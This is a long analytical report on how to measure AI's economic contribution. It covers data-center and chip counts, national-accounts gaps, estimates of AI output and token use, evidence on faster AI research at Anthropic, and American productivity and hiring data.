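Small sites are the largest gap in the satellite method. News reports and permits tend to mention big projects, and Epoch warns that many data centers below 100 MW could together provide significant computing capacity. Horinger was below that size until the summer of 2026. Some buildings show little from the outside, even at close range. Amazon's standard design has no obvious exterior fans but can house tens of thousands of AI chips, and water-cooled chillers are usually indoors. Epoch expects such designs to become less practical as chips draw more power. An owner trying to hide a site would have further options.

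Chip counts have the opposite weakness because they include idle chips. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing to approve large-scale imports. An H200 calculates as fast as an H100, so these chips equal a third of ChinaTalk's estimate for all AI chips inside China. Whether they count as Chinese capacity depends on whether the analyst includes Hong Kong, but they produce nothing while in storage.

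Computing rented abroad is harder still to count. ChinaTalk's median estimate for it is about a million H100-equivalents, more than for any other source in its table. Much of this computing is in Southeast Asia, including a cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia. Satellite images and customs records would both place those chips in Malaysia. Epoch AI warns in *Data on AI Chip Owners* that even its ownership figures do not show who uses the chips. For example, Colossus 2 belongs to SpaceX, but Anthropic uses it too. A country could therefore raise its output with AI while its own data centers, imports and electricity use barely changed.

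H100-equivalents, which compare chips by calculation speed, can misstate how useful those chips are. Before April 2025, Chinese companies legally bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20 chips. These count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents because they calculate slowly, but their fast memory arguably makes each one better than an H100 at inference, which means running a finished model for its users. The measure probably overstates the capacity of Huawei's chips, which have less mature software and probably achieve less of their rated speed. Inference matters most for judging economic effects, and a measure based only on calculation speed can misstate inference capacity by a large factor.

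### Capacity is an input

A perfect count of AI capacity would show what a country could do with AI, but not how much it has produced. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that pace, capacity grows more than a hundredfold in four years, yet world output grew by only about 3 percent a year.

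The count does measure one source of faster growth fairly directly, which is spending on the data centers themselves. In the United States, investment in AI data centers, hardware and networking reached 1.4 percent of GDP in early 2026, double the earlier 0.7 percent. China's GDP is roughly $20 trillion. To raise its growth by one point through this spending alone, China would have to spend at least $200 billion more than the year before, and more than that if it imported any of the equipment. At Epoch's price, $200 billion buys more than 5 GW, or about thirty sites like Horinger on top of the previous year's construction. Epoch's researchers would probably notice this early, since Horinger took 20 months from the first clearing of land to the first working building.

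For the other routes, capacity mostly limits how much AI could add to growth. AI is unlikely to explain a jump in growth in a country with few chips, little rented computing and no access to foreign AI services. A large count is much weaker evidence for AI-driven growth than a small count is against it. The 81,000 H100-equivalents at Horinger could be training a model that nobody will use or running a service in constant demand, and the cooling fans would run either way. To tell these apart, an observer has to estimate how much people use the chips and what the results are worth.

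## Estimating how much AI is used and what it produces

GDP is a poor measure of what a country's AI chips produce, because firms buy most AI as an input, its price falls steeply, and households get much of theirs free. Observers need a separate estimate of AI output, based either on the electricity and chips used to produce it or on records of how much people use it.

### How AI gets lost in the national accounts

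Suppose an accounting firm buys nothing from other firms and charges households 100 for its work, then starts paying an AI company 5 to do part of that work. The AI company's value added is 5, the accounting firm's falls to 95, and GDP is still 100. GDP rises only if the firm sells more, or if the workers it no longer needs produce something elsewhere. If competition then forces the firm to cut its price to 90 for the same work, real GDP should still be 100. But if the price index captures only half of the cut, the statistical office will divide 90 by 0.95 and record a fall in real GDP to 94.7.

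Free services cause a similar loss. A household that stops paying a translator and uses a free chatbot lowers GDP by the translator's fee until it spends the money on something else. Coyle and Poquiz (2025) report in *Making AI Count* that only about 15.5 million of ChatGPT's 400 million weekly users paid for the standard subscription in May 2025. They warn that measured output could fall while people are better off, for instance if a chatbot triages patients accurately and saves them a visit to the doctor. Many statistical offices also value public services at cost, so a school that uses AI to do the same teaching with fewer paid hours would seem to produce less.

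National accounts can miss improvements in AI even when firms pay for it. Brookings' *Counting AI* describes a company whose in-house model becomes twice as useful at the same recorded cost. Statistical offices value the model at cost, so they record no growth. They also record no growth when a software maker adds AI features to a product without raising its price, unless the price index adjusts for the better quality.

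The 2025 revision of the international accounting standard, the System of National Accounts, addresses a small part of this problem. It makes AI a separate type of software, so AI investment should appear on its own line. This does not change GDP, because software already counted as investment. The revision also treats data as an asset, valued at its production cost plus a mark-up. Coyle and Poquiz point out that cost is a weak measure of data's value, since the same data become more valuable as the models trained on them improve. AI services that firms buy still count as inputs, and free services still add nothing to measured household consumption.

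Starting to count data as an asset can look like economic growth. Suppose firms spend 1 percent of GDP on collecting data for their own use, which the statistics office has always treated as a running cost. Under the new standard this spending counts as investment, so GDP rises by 1 percent, as much as the moderate rise in growth would add in a year. If the office revises earlier years in the same way, its figures will show no jump, but a weak or dishonest office might leave those years unrevised. Countries will probably adopt the standard slowly and unevenly, so observers should check which standard each year's figure follows.

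### From electricity to spending

Korinek and McKelvey avoid these problems by estimating American AI output from the production side. They start with projections of the electricity that AI data centers use, and then use the power draw of each type of chip and its share of the total stock to work out how long the chips ran:

chip-hours = electricity used / electricity per chip-hour

compute spending = chip-hours × hourly rent of a chip

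As an illustration, if a chip and its share of the cooling and other equipment use 1.4 kW, one terawatt-hour powers about 714 million chip-hours of computing, worth about $1.4 billion at a rent of $2 an hour. Korinek and McKelvey use the lowest contract rent they can find for each type of chip and keep it constant over time. They apply the rent even when a company owns its chips, so free services and in-house research count too.

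| Year | Compute spending | Computing (million H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $37 billion | 1.1 |
| 2024 | $90 billion | 3.4 |
| 2025 | $219 billion | 10.7 |

Spending grew about 2.4-fold each year and computing about 3.1-fold, so a dollar bought roughly 30 percent more computing than the year before. As a check, Korinek and McKelvey also estimated spending from chip sales, and the two estimates agreed once they adjusted for chip sales being worldwide. The check is useful but not fully independent, since both estimates use Epoch AI's datasets.

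An outsider can apply the same method to a country that publishes nothing. The American figures for 2025 come to about $20,500 of computing per H100-equivalent. ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China would then imply about $37 billion of computing a year, or 0.2 percent of Chinese GDP. That is what the United States spent in 2023. The calculation assumes that Chinese chips rent at American prices and run as many hours, so it gives only an order of magnitude.

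### From spending to output

Korinek and McKelvey next build a price index, which accounts for most of the growth they find. They use weekly prices from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use many companies' models. AI companies charge by the token, roughly a fragment of a word. For each level of performance on standard tests, the index tracks the price per token of the cheapest model that reaches it. A new top level enters the index only in the month after it first appears, so its arrival does not itself count as a price cut.

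At constant performance, the price of a token fell by about 97 percent a year, which means that a dollar bought 35 times as many tokens. But newer models also use more tokens to answer the same question, about 2.2 times as many each year. Dividing 35 by 2.2 gives 16, so a dollar bought about 16 times as much inference, and its price fell by 94 percent. For 2025 the growth of inference output is therefore

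2.4 (growth in spending) × 16 (output per dollar) ≈ 39

Training output grew almost ninefold, because computing grew 3.1-fold and better methods cut the computing needed to train a model of given performance by about 65 percent a year, which multiplies output by another 2.8. The average of 39 and 9 is about 24, or growth of nearly 2,300 percent.

National accounts could hardly produce such a number. According to Korinek and McKelvey, a quality-adjusted price fall of 20 to 30 percent a year is already extreme for a statistical agency. The accounts also struggle with slower improvements. Official price indexes for chips understated price falls for years, even though chips were known to be improving quickly.

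### How sturdy the estimate is

AI companies do not publish how they divide their chips between training and inference, so Korinek and McKelvey assume an equal split based on scattered reports. Even if inference took only 30 percent of the spending, total output in 2025 would still have grown about 18-fold, and at 70 percent it would have grown about 30-fold. A split that changed during the year would affect the separate estimates for training and inference more than the total. If the inference share rose from 40 to 60 percent within a year, inference output would have grown 58-fold instead of 39-fold, and training output only sixfold.

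They also assume that the profit margin on inference stays constant, because they take spending from the cost of computing and prices from what customers pay. Suppose AI companies charged 1.5 times their computing cost at the start of a year and sold at cost by the end. Part of the fall in prices would then come from lower margins, and inference output would have grown only 26-fold. Revenue data suggest that margins widened instead, which would make the estimate too low. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts the revenue growth of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, at 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, against 2.4-fold for compute spending. If the whole gap in 2025 came from wider margins, inference output grew about 75-fold. But some of the gap probably reflects a shift of chips from training to inference, or these companies taking customers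 from others.

The method's most serious weakness is that it treats test scores as economic value. Conversable Economist, an economics blog, objects that it adjusts for what AI can do but ignores how much buyers value it. Extra speed and skill may be worth a lot up to a point and little after that. If each doubling raised the value to users by only 25 percent, a sixteenfold gain (four doublings) would multiply that value by 1.25⁴, or about 2.4, and inference output would have grown sixfold. That is still very fast, but less than a fifth of the original estimate. Korinek and McKelvey accept the objection in part, noting that people use powerful models for simple tasks and use AI where it helps only slightly.

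Recent Chinese prices cast doubt on extending the index into 2026. 金融界's *国内Token日均消耗量2026年6月约500万亿，为2025年12月近4倍* (2026) summarizes a report by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute. The average standardized price of Chinese AI services rose from 6.8 yuan in the second half of 2025 to 13.46 yuan in 2026, after two years of price wars. Typical foreign models released in 2026 cost 117.8 yuan. These averages depend on which models are on sale, so they can rise while the price of a given level of performance keeps falling. Still, customers who pay twice as much for newer models presumably value the improvement, unless a shortage of chips leaves them no choice.

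Korinek and McKelvey expect that once AI can replace workers across much of the economy, buyers will compare its price with wages instead of the price of last year's AI, and the price may stop falling. Growth in AI capacity would then show up in GDP, perhaps abruptly. While prices fall as fast as volumes rise, AI's share of total spending barely changes and growth in AI output adds little to GDP. That share is therefore worth tracking alongside quality-adjusted AI output.

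### A separate GDP for AI

Korinek and McKelvey also propose an "AI GDP". They imagine that all data centers and AI laboratories are on an island that imports electricity, labor and chips from the human economy and sells it AI services. The island's GDP is its final output minus its imported inputs. In billions of dollars, for 2025:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Training, counted as investment in models | 109.6 |
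| AI services sold | 164.4 |
| Electricity | −11.9 |
| Labor for building and running AI services | −11.0 |
| Data-center labor | −0.4 |
| AI GDP | 250.7 |

Chips do not appear because the island imports them and installs them as investment, so the two entries cancel. Most of the other items depend on assumptions. The sales figure is 1.5 times the cost of inference computing, and services labor is a provisional 10 percent of it.

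The total is about as large as the revenue of American passenger airlines. Adding it to ordinary GDP would count much of it twice, because GDP already includes that part in the prices of goods that firms made with AI. The total also makes no deduction for chips wearing out or becoming obsolete, even though much of the rent in the calculation covers those losses.

The quality-adjusted version is much harder to interpret. Valued at 2023 prices, AI GDP rises from $42 billion in 2023 to $31 trillion in 2025, roughly the size of the whole American economy. Nobody would have paid 2023 prices for that quantity of AI, so the figure doesn't measure what AI contributed. *Measuring the AI Economy Before GDP Can See It*, a review of the paper, similarly treats the growth figures as signals of productive capacity rather than of growth in GDP or welfare, and recommends publishing them with ranges for the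 main assumptions.

Korinek and McKelvey estimate that AI's quality gains would have added 2 percentage points to American growth in 2024 and 4 in 2025 if all of them had passed into final output. They call this an upper bound and do not claim that mismeasured AI distorts today's GDP much. Economists who looked for a large hidden contribution from the internet found a small one, because the internet mostly helped people do their own work. Korinek and McKelvey think AI may turn out differently if it can do the work itself. Korinek also works at the Anthropic Institute, which belongs to an AI company, though he wrote the paper in his academic roles.

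In their policy brief *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) ask statistical agencies to start separate "satellite" accounts for AI, which would leave headline GDP unchanged. Their spending estimate is the most useful part of the brief for an outside observer, because it needs little from the government concerned and doesn't depend on the 94 percent price fall.

### Counting tokens

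Token counts are the most direct record of AI use, because providers bill their customers by them. Brookings proposes an American index that would convert every provider's counts into a common unit and break them down by industry and region. China already publishes national totals. The earliest, for early 2024, is about 100 billion tokens a day, according to TechNode's *China's daily AI token calls reach 140 trillion* (2026).

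| Date | Tokens processed in China per day |
|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 0.1 trillion |
| December 2025 | about 130 trillion |
| March 2026 | 140 trillion |
| June 2026 | 500 trillion |

*'Token economy' emerging as AI use soars in China, experts tell conference* (Jiang, 2026) also gives the March figure, and *China's daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (TechNode, 2026) gives the June figure. The December figure follows from the state institute's finding that use in June was nearly four times as high as in December.

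In this series, use grew by less than a tenth between December and March and then 3.6-fold between March and June. AI agents may have spread very quickly in the spring, but it seems at least as likely that the March and June figures cover different providers or count different things. Xinhua reported in December 2026 that China was still completing its standards for metering tokens.

A forecast for the whole year doesn't fit either. CGTN's *China's token consumption to reach 100 quadrillion in 2026, says report* (2026) gives an expected total of 100 quadrillion tokens. But if use had stayed at 500 trillion a day from July to December, those six months would come to 92 quadrillion, and the first half of the year adds close to 40. Either the forecast uses a narrower count or its compilers expected use to fall.

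Observers can also compare tokens with computing capacity. Xinhua's *1일 평균 사용량 140조 개 이상...中 토큰 경제, 新 성장 동력으로 부상* (2026) gives official AI computing capacity of 2,185 EFLOPS in June 2026, up 177 percent in a year. That growth rate matches the 788 EFLOPS reported a year earlier, so the definition probably hasn't changed. The 2026 capacity equals about 2.2 million H100-equivalents. At 500 trillion tokens a day, each one would have to process about 2,600 tokens a second around the clock, even if none did any training. That rate would be high for newly written text, but it is more plausible if most of the tokens are text that models only read, which takes far less computing.

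TechNode explains that AI agents repeatedly retrieve information, reread their context and process feedback, so one user request can use many times as many tokens as a chat. Tencent's Hunyuan 3 model processed 68 times as many tokens in its first week as its predecessor had, but Tencent's customers presumably did not get 68 times as much done. Some of the growth in tokens therefore reflects a more wasteful or more thorough way of working.

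Multiplying tokens by list prices also fails. If 13.46 yuan is the price of a million tokens, the usual unit, then 500 trillion tokens a day would cost about 2.5 trillion yuan a year, twice what Tian and colleagues estimate for China's entire AI sector in 2025. Most of the tokens must be free, heavily discounted or used inside the companies that produce them. Xinhua reported in December that AI services are moving from free trials to payment by use, so revenue may soon become a better guide than volume, though it will rise faster than use as people start paying for services they already had.

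Chinese officials have begun to reward token volume, which gives them a reason to exaggerate it, since reporting growth makes them look successful. Local governments are building "token factories" and giving small firms token loans and free vouchers, which the firms have an incentive to use up. Beijing is drawing up a grading standard for token factories based partly on how fast they process tokens. Observers should expect the same pressure on token counts as on local GDP figures, and should check them against computing capacity and company revenue.

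### Who is using it, and where

Usage reports from AI companies cover many countries at once, and governments do not control them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes an index calculated as a country's share of Claude use divided by its share of the working-age population. A score of 1 means average use per working-age person. In the September 2025 edition, Israel scored about 7 and India about 0.3. Such an index is good for comparing open countries, but it covers only one company's customers, so a country's score will fall if its people switch to a rival.

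It also has no data on China, where Anthropic does not sell its services. Blocked users often reach foreign AI by disguising their location, and their use is then counted in the country where they appear to be. A small country that hosts many such connections may look far more advanced in AI use than it is.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, leave even less of a trace. Xinhua cites an official's figure of more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open models worldwide, but download counts don't measure use. An automated system may download the same model thousands of times, and a company may run a single copy on its own servers all day for years without anyone outside knowing.

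OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, covers only part of AI use. According to Xinhua, Chinese models had led American ones in its weekly figures for 13 weeks by late July 2026. The ranking overstates the share of cheap models because OpenRouter's customers are developers who shop around, while large clients of American AI companies usually buy from them directly. It also shows where a model comes from, not where its users are. The same caution applies to Korinek and McKelvey's price index, which uses data from this marketplace.

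An estimate of one country's use would have to add up several flows:

AI use = AI served at home − AI sold abroad + AI bought from abroad + open models run privately

China's token counts mainly measure the first term, though they may include some of what the country sells abroad. Those sales may grow, since Beijing is marketing AI services to developing countries and Guangdong is exploring a scheme that would send only the results of inference across borders. The counts miss the last two terms. If Chinese firms replace disguised use of American models with domestic ones, the official total will rise even if the country uses no more AI. In a country with few chips, official figures are more likely to miss growth in AI use, because any payments for AI served from abroad would be scattered among its imports of services.

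Surveys can fill part of the gap, but they mostly ask whether people use AI, not how much. Brookings, citing official surveys, reports that about 18 percent of American firms in December 2025 had used AI in the previous two weeks. The share in manufacturing was roughly 10 to 15 percent. A Chinese official says more than 30 percent of China's larger manufacturers use AI. The two manufacturing figures aren't comparable, because the Chinese one leaves out firms with sales below 20 million yuan and may count older technology such as automatic inspection cameras.

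| Evidence | What it covers best | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity and chips | Total AI activity at home | Who uses it, and whether it is worth anything |
| Official token counts | Changes in volume, if definitions hold | Foreign and private use; the value of a token |
| Company usage reports | Comparisons among open countries | Blocked countries, rivals' customers |
| Surveys of firms | Spread across industries | Intensity of use |
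| Revenue of AI companies | What buyers will pay | Free services, in-house use |

### Faster research inside AI companies

The pace of AI research could give the earliest warning, and the most detailed evidence on it comes from a single company, Anthropic. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working there from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the METR staff held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and AI use.

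METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main published measurement is an index that combines many tests of AI ability. Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8), but other reasonable choices in the analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4.

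METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If Anthropic's progress doubled, AI would have added 0.8 of the original pace and everything else 0.2, so the company was moving about 1.7 times as fast (2 ÷ 1.2) as it would have without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training computing did not cause the acceleration, so an observer tracking only the company's chips and power use would have missed it.

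Test scores of released models would probably not have revealed the speed-up either. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could still claim that a single model made a jump and that progress otherwise continued at its old pace. The speed-up is clear only when the data include models that Anthropic has not released.

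Much of the rest of the evidence is secret. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could speed up other AI developers. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, which an outsider would need to judge whether the acceleration will continue. METR warns that the public has to rely on METR's judgment more than is ideal, and that it could lose access in future if it criticizes redactions.

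Companies' own statements are a weak substitute. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, the company was less certain and thought it plausible that it had passed that factor. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was arguably true but misleading. METR (2026) had also reviewed Anthropic's February report on the subject and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion.

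Anthropic's safety policy uses a twofold speedup as a threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company counts progress as dramatically accelerated when it observes or expects capabilities to improve twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed it in July. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, citing its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models rather than anything observed in current ones.

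Counts of research output have the same flaw as counts of tokens. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that this implies each researcher's effective output at least doubled, if the code is as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree. AI tends to write a lot of code, and only people inside the company can judge how much of it was needed.

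METR considers the link between test scores and wider real-world ability uncertain. For monitoring, the access METR had may matter more than its estimate. Even with about a year of scores, unreleased models and the company's consent, its interval for the main index ran from 1.5 to 2.8. A company in a closed country could refuse such access, leaving outsiders to judge it only by its released models. If it kept its best models for itself or the state, a slow public trend would not be evidence that its research was slow.

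## Telling AI apart from other causes of growth

Growth can rise in the same years as AI use for reasons unrelated to AI. Credit booms, wars and recoveries have sped up economies many times, so it makes sense to check how much of the growth they explain first and attribute only the rest to AI.

### Rival causes

Governments can raise growth quickly by expanding credit. At the rate the Fed Board economists found for China, extra lending worth 2 percent of GDP would add 2.4 percent to output, more than the moderate rise in growth would add in two years. Prices and imports usually climb while lending is growing, and the effect on output fades once it stops.

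When oil prices rise, an oil exporter's economy can seem to grow even if it produces no more oil. If oil makes up a fifth of GDP and its price rises by 30 percent, nominal GDP rises by 6 percent. If consumer prices have barely moved, a statistical office that uses them as the deflator will record most of that as real growth.

Recovery from a slump is easy to mistake for a new trend. If a country normally grows by 4 percent a year and its output has fallen 6 percent below its usual path, catching up over three years requires growth of about 6.2 percent a year. Growth then drops back to 4 percent. The observer should therefore compare the level of output with its path before the slump.

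War production raises GDP because the accounts count shells as well as tractors. Wages help distinguish it from AI, because the army and the arms factories compete for workers, which raises pay even in office jobs that AI could do. A change in statistical method is easier to detect, since it usually raises the level of GDP without any increase in production, as Nigeria's change of base year did.

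| Cause | Prices | Hiring | What to check from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulus and credit | Rise | Strong in most industries | Bank lending, partners' exports to the country |
| Commodity boom | Rise, above all for exports | Strong in mining, building and shops | World price and export volume |
| Recovery | Little change at first | Strong where firms had cut jobs | Output against its path before the slump |
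| War production | Rise | Workers scarce almost everywhere | State budget, partners' exports of machine tools |
| Change of method | No change | No change | Old and new series for the same year |
| Building data centers | Rise for chips, memory and power | Strong in construction, little elsewhere | Chip imports, satellite images of sites |
| Using AI | Fall where firms use it most | Weak in jobs AI can do | Productivity, job advertisements, company accounts |

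AI has two rows because companies spend money on data centers well before anyone gets much work out of them.

### How much data centers add to American growth

Even with good US statistics, economists reached very different estimates of how much data centers added to growth. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that, without investment in information-processing equipment and software, the US economy would have grown at an annual rate of just 0.1 percent in the first half of 2025 (Lichtenberg 2025, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*). Others made similar claims, including J.P. Morgan, which credited AI spending with 1.1 percentage points of growth.

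These calculations leave out imports, which the national accounts subtract from spending. In *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) subtracted imports for the first three quarters of 2025. On that basis, technology investment added about 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2 percentage points to annualized growth of −0.6, 3.8 and 4.3 percent. They put its average share of growth at around 20 percent, though their rounded quarterly figures imply closer to 15. Consumer spending added far more than technology investment in the second and third quarters.

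Economists at the Federal Reserve Board have published a way to repeat the exercise every quarter. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, calculate each category's contribution roughly as

contribution to growth = share of GDP in the previous quarter × annualized real growth of the category

If computers are 1 percent of GDP and companies buy 10 percent more of them in a quarter, the contribution to annualized GDP growth is 0.01 × 4 × 10, or 0.4 points. Soto and colleagues add up the contributions from software, data centers, power facilities and computers, then subtract net imports of computers and parts. Because households buy some of those imports, the researchers subtract only a fraction of them, equal to the share of capital goods in the country's imports of capital and consumer goods. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) gives the results for two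 quarters.

| Estimate | Before subtracting imports | After |
|---|---|---|
| Carpinelli and colleagues, first quarter of 2025 | Over 1 point | 0.3 points |
| Soto and colleagues, fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.75 points | 0.14 points |
| Soto and colleagues, first quarter of 2026 | 1.18 points | 0.73 points |
| Furman, level of GDP by the third quarter of 2026 | 1.3 percent of GDP | 0.3 percent |

The last row is Furman's newer estimate, from *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026). Furman used the Federal Reserve's large model of the American economy to estimate what would have happened without the boom. He counted only spending above its 2015–2022 trend, which reached 1.3 percent of GDP by the third quarter of 2026, and assumed that companies import 75 percent of it. In the model, the building boom alone raised GDP by about 0.3 percent and lowered unemployment by about 0.1 percentage points. Including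 the rise in share prices, which makes households richer and more willing to spend, the boom raised GDP by 0.6 percent and lowered unemployment by 0.3 points.

Furman's result is a level and the other rows are growth rates, so his 0.3 percent after a little over two years means about 0.13 points of extra growth a year. Soto and colleagues get a larger figure partly because they count software and power facilities and do not subtract an earlier trend. Furman's model also lets interest rates rise in response to the boom, which discourages other investment. Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centers did fall, from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent. Furman stresses that his is only one model, but it estimates the right quantity for attribution, because deleting data centers from the accounts assumes that nothing else would have taken their place.

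Larger claims continued into 2026. Pantheon Macroeconomics attributed nearly a fifth of the 2.2 percent growth over the previous year to AI investment, and a third to AI investment and the effect of share prices together, according to Edwards (2026), in *AI capex and the ‘wealth effect’ from tech stocks (like Nvidia)*. The Overshoot, an economics newsletter, found that capital spending by the five largest cloud companies rose from 1 to about 2 percent of GDP in the year to early 2026, apparently contributing a full point of the 6 percent nominal growth. Subtracting imports at Furman's share would leave about a quarter of a point, and some of the companies' spending is on sites in other countries.

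The imported equipment that the United States subtracts when calculating its GDP counts as output in the country that made it. Carpinelli and colleagues find that American server imports came largely from Mexico and Vietnam. Growth in a country that assembles servers could therefore rise because of AI even if nobody there uses it, and it would fall if American companies stopped building data centers.

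Data centers also earn money once they open. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that a rack of 72 AI chips costs about $4.5 million to install and rents for $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year, with running costs of about $0.2 million. They conclude that revenue from new data centers could soon add as much to GDP as building them did. For that to happen, the data centers must be fully used, rents must stay stable, and most sales must go to final buyers. The last condition is doubtful, since firms buy most AI services as inputs.

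### Whether productivity rose where AI is in use

If AI is making the economy more productive, industries whose work it can do should pull ahead of the rest. Economists test this by giving each industry an exposure score, usually the share of its tasks that AI could speed up or take over, and estimating

growth(i,t) = industry effect(i) + period effect(t) + β × exposure(i) × after(t) + error

The variable "after" is 0 before AI became available and 1 from then on. The industry effect removes lasting differences between industries, and the period effect removes changes common to all of them. Suppose growth rises from 3 to 4 percent in exposed industries and from 1 to 1.5 percent in the others. The test attributes to AI the half-point difference between these increases, not the full 2.5-point gap between the two groups' growth rates afterward.

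If AI raised growth by one percentage point in every industry, the period effect would absorb all of it, β would be zero, and the method would not detect AI's contribution. The method can also overstate AI's effect on total growth, for instance when exposed industries grow by taking customers from the others.

Soto and colleagues sort American industries into three groups by exposure to AI and track output per hour worked. Productivity has grown faster in the most exposed industries (information, finance and professional services) than in construction or hospitality. But each group's trend has stayed much the same over time, so the lead probably predates generative AI. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve Board staff paper, similarly conclude that productivity growth across the American economy picked up mostly before generative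 AI spread.

In *AI Utilization and Economic Performance*, Makridis, Highfill and Samuels looked within states, combining a Gallup survey of how often workers use AI with output data for each industry in each state from 2016 to 2024. Industries where workers reported frequent use in 2025 and 2026 had grown faster since 2020. That timing weakens the case that AI caused the growth, because ChatGPT was not released until November 2022. Thriving companies may instead have adopted AI sooner. The pattern also disappeared when the researchers used employers' reports of AI use broken down only by industry, and they call their estimates descriptive.

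Experiments consistently find that people finish tasks faster with AI. The economist Alex Imas concluded in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* (March 2026) that newly revised national figures were beginning to show productivity gains from AI. Carollo and colleagues, who did most of their analysis three months later, were not convinced. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed executives at American companies and found that AI use was widespread but shallow, and that measured gains lagged behind the gains executives perceived. Furman thinks there are signs of a small effect but calls them "debatable and not large".

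A small gain that most statistics still miss would fit all of this, as well as the history of earlier technologies, where productivity rose years after the investment. But an observer who accepts a delay of any length can never reject the AI explanation, so it is better to say beforehand how long a delay is reasonable.

### The missing white-collar jobs

Hiring reacts faster than productivity does. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) summarizes a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which finds that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if their number had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the gap to people companies never hired, and names AI as one possible cause, along with higher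 interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring spree.

The estimated shortfall in white-collar jobs depends on the growth path assumed for them. There are 31.9 million actual jobs against 33.4 million expected, but the whole gap would disappear if the underlying growth of white-collar work had slowed by about 0.7 percentage points a year since 2019. The United States has roughly 160 million jobs, so if AI did all the work of the missing 1.5 million, output per worker would be about 1 percent higher. Spread over three years, that is 0.3 points a year, and GDP would rise only if the people who would have held those jobs worked elsewhere.

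The most detailed evidence that AI is involved comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million workers a month at companies that use the payroll firm ADP, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and compared workers of the same age. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by 10 percent in the other three. Employment of young people in the exposed jobs was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). The shortfall was 15 percent a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and the declines were concentrated in jobs where people use AI to replace tasks rather than to help with them.

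Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, used monthly unemployment insurance records to calculate the risk of being on benefits in each occupation and state. In AI-exposed occupations, this risk began to rise in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's launch, and then leveled off. This risk also followed interest rates. Exposure seemed to have a large effect after the launch, but the effect was no longer significant once the model included interest rates. In 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles, graduates from 2021 onward were already entering exposed jobs less often than earlier graduates.

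Young people who never got a first job usually cannot claim unemployment benefits, so the insurance records miss the group in which Brynjolfsson and colleagues find the damage. The LinkedIn profiles cover that group, but only for jobs that began by the end of 2024. The payroll gap kept widening until mid-2026, long after interest rates had peaked, so rates alone can't easily explain it. But the gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, some of it predates generative AI, and it is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have measured a causal effect.

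Census Bureau research falls between these positions. *You're (not) Hired* (2026) compares industries within states and finds that employment of 22- to 24-year-olds in the fifth of industries most exposed to AI fell by 12 percent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release. Interest rates may explain up to a quarter of the relative decline. *Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) scores college majors by the jobs their graduates took before AI spread, so that students' reactions to AI cannot affect the score. According to the Census Bureau's summary, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 percent among the most exposed graduates, partly because they moved to lower-paying sectors.

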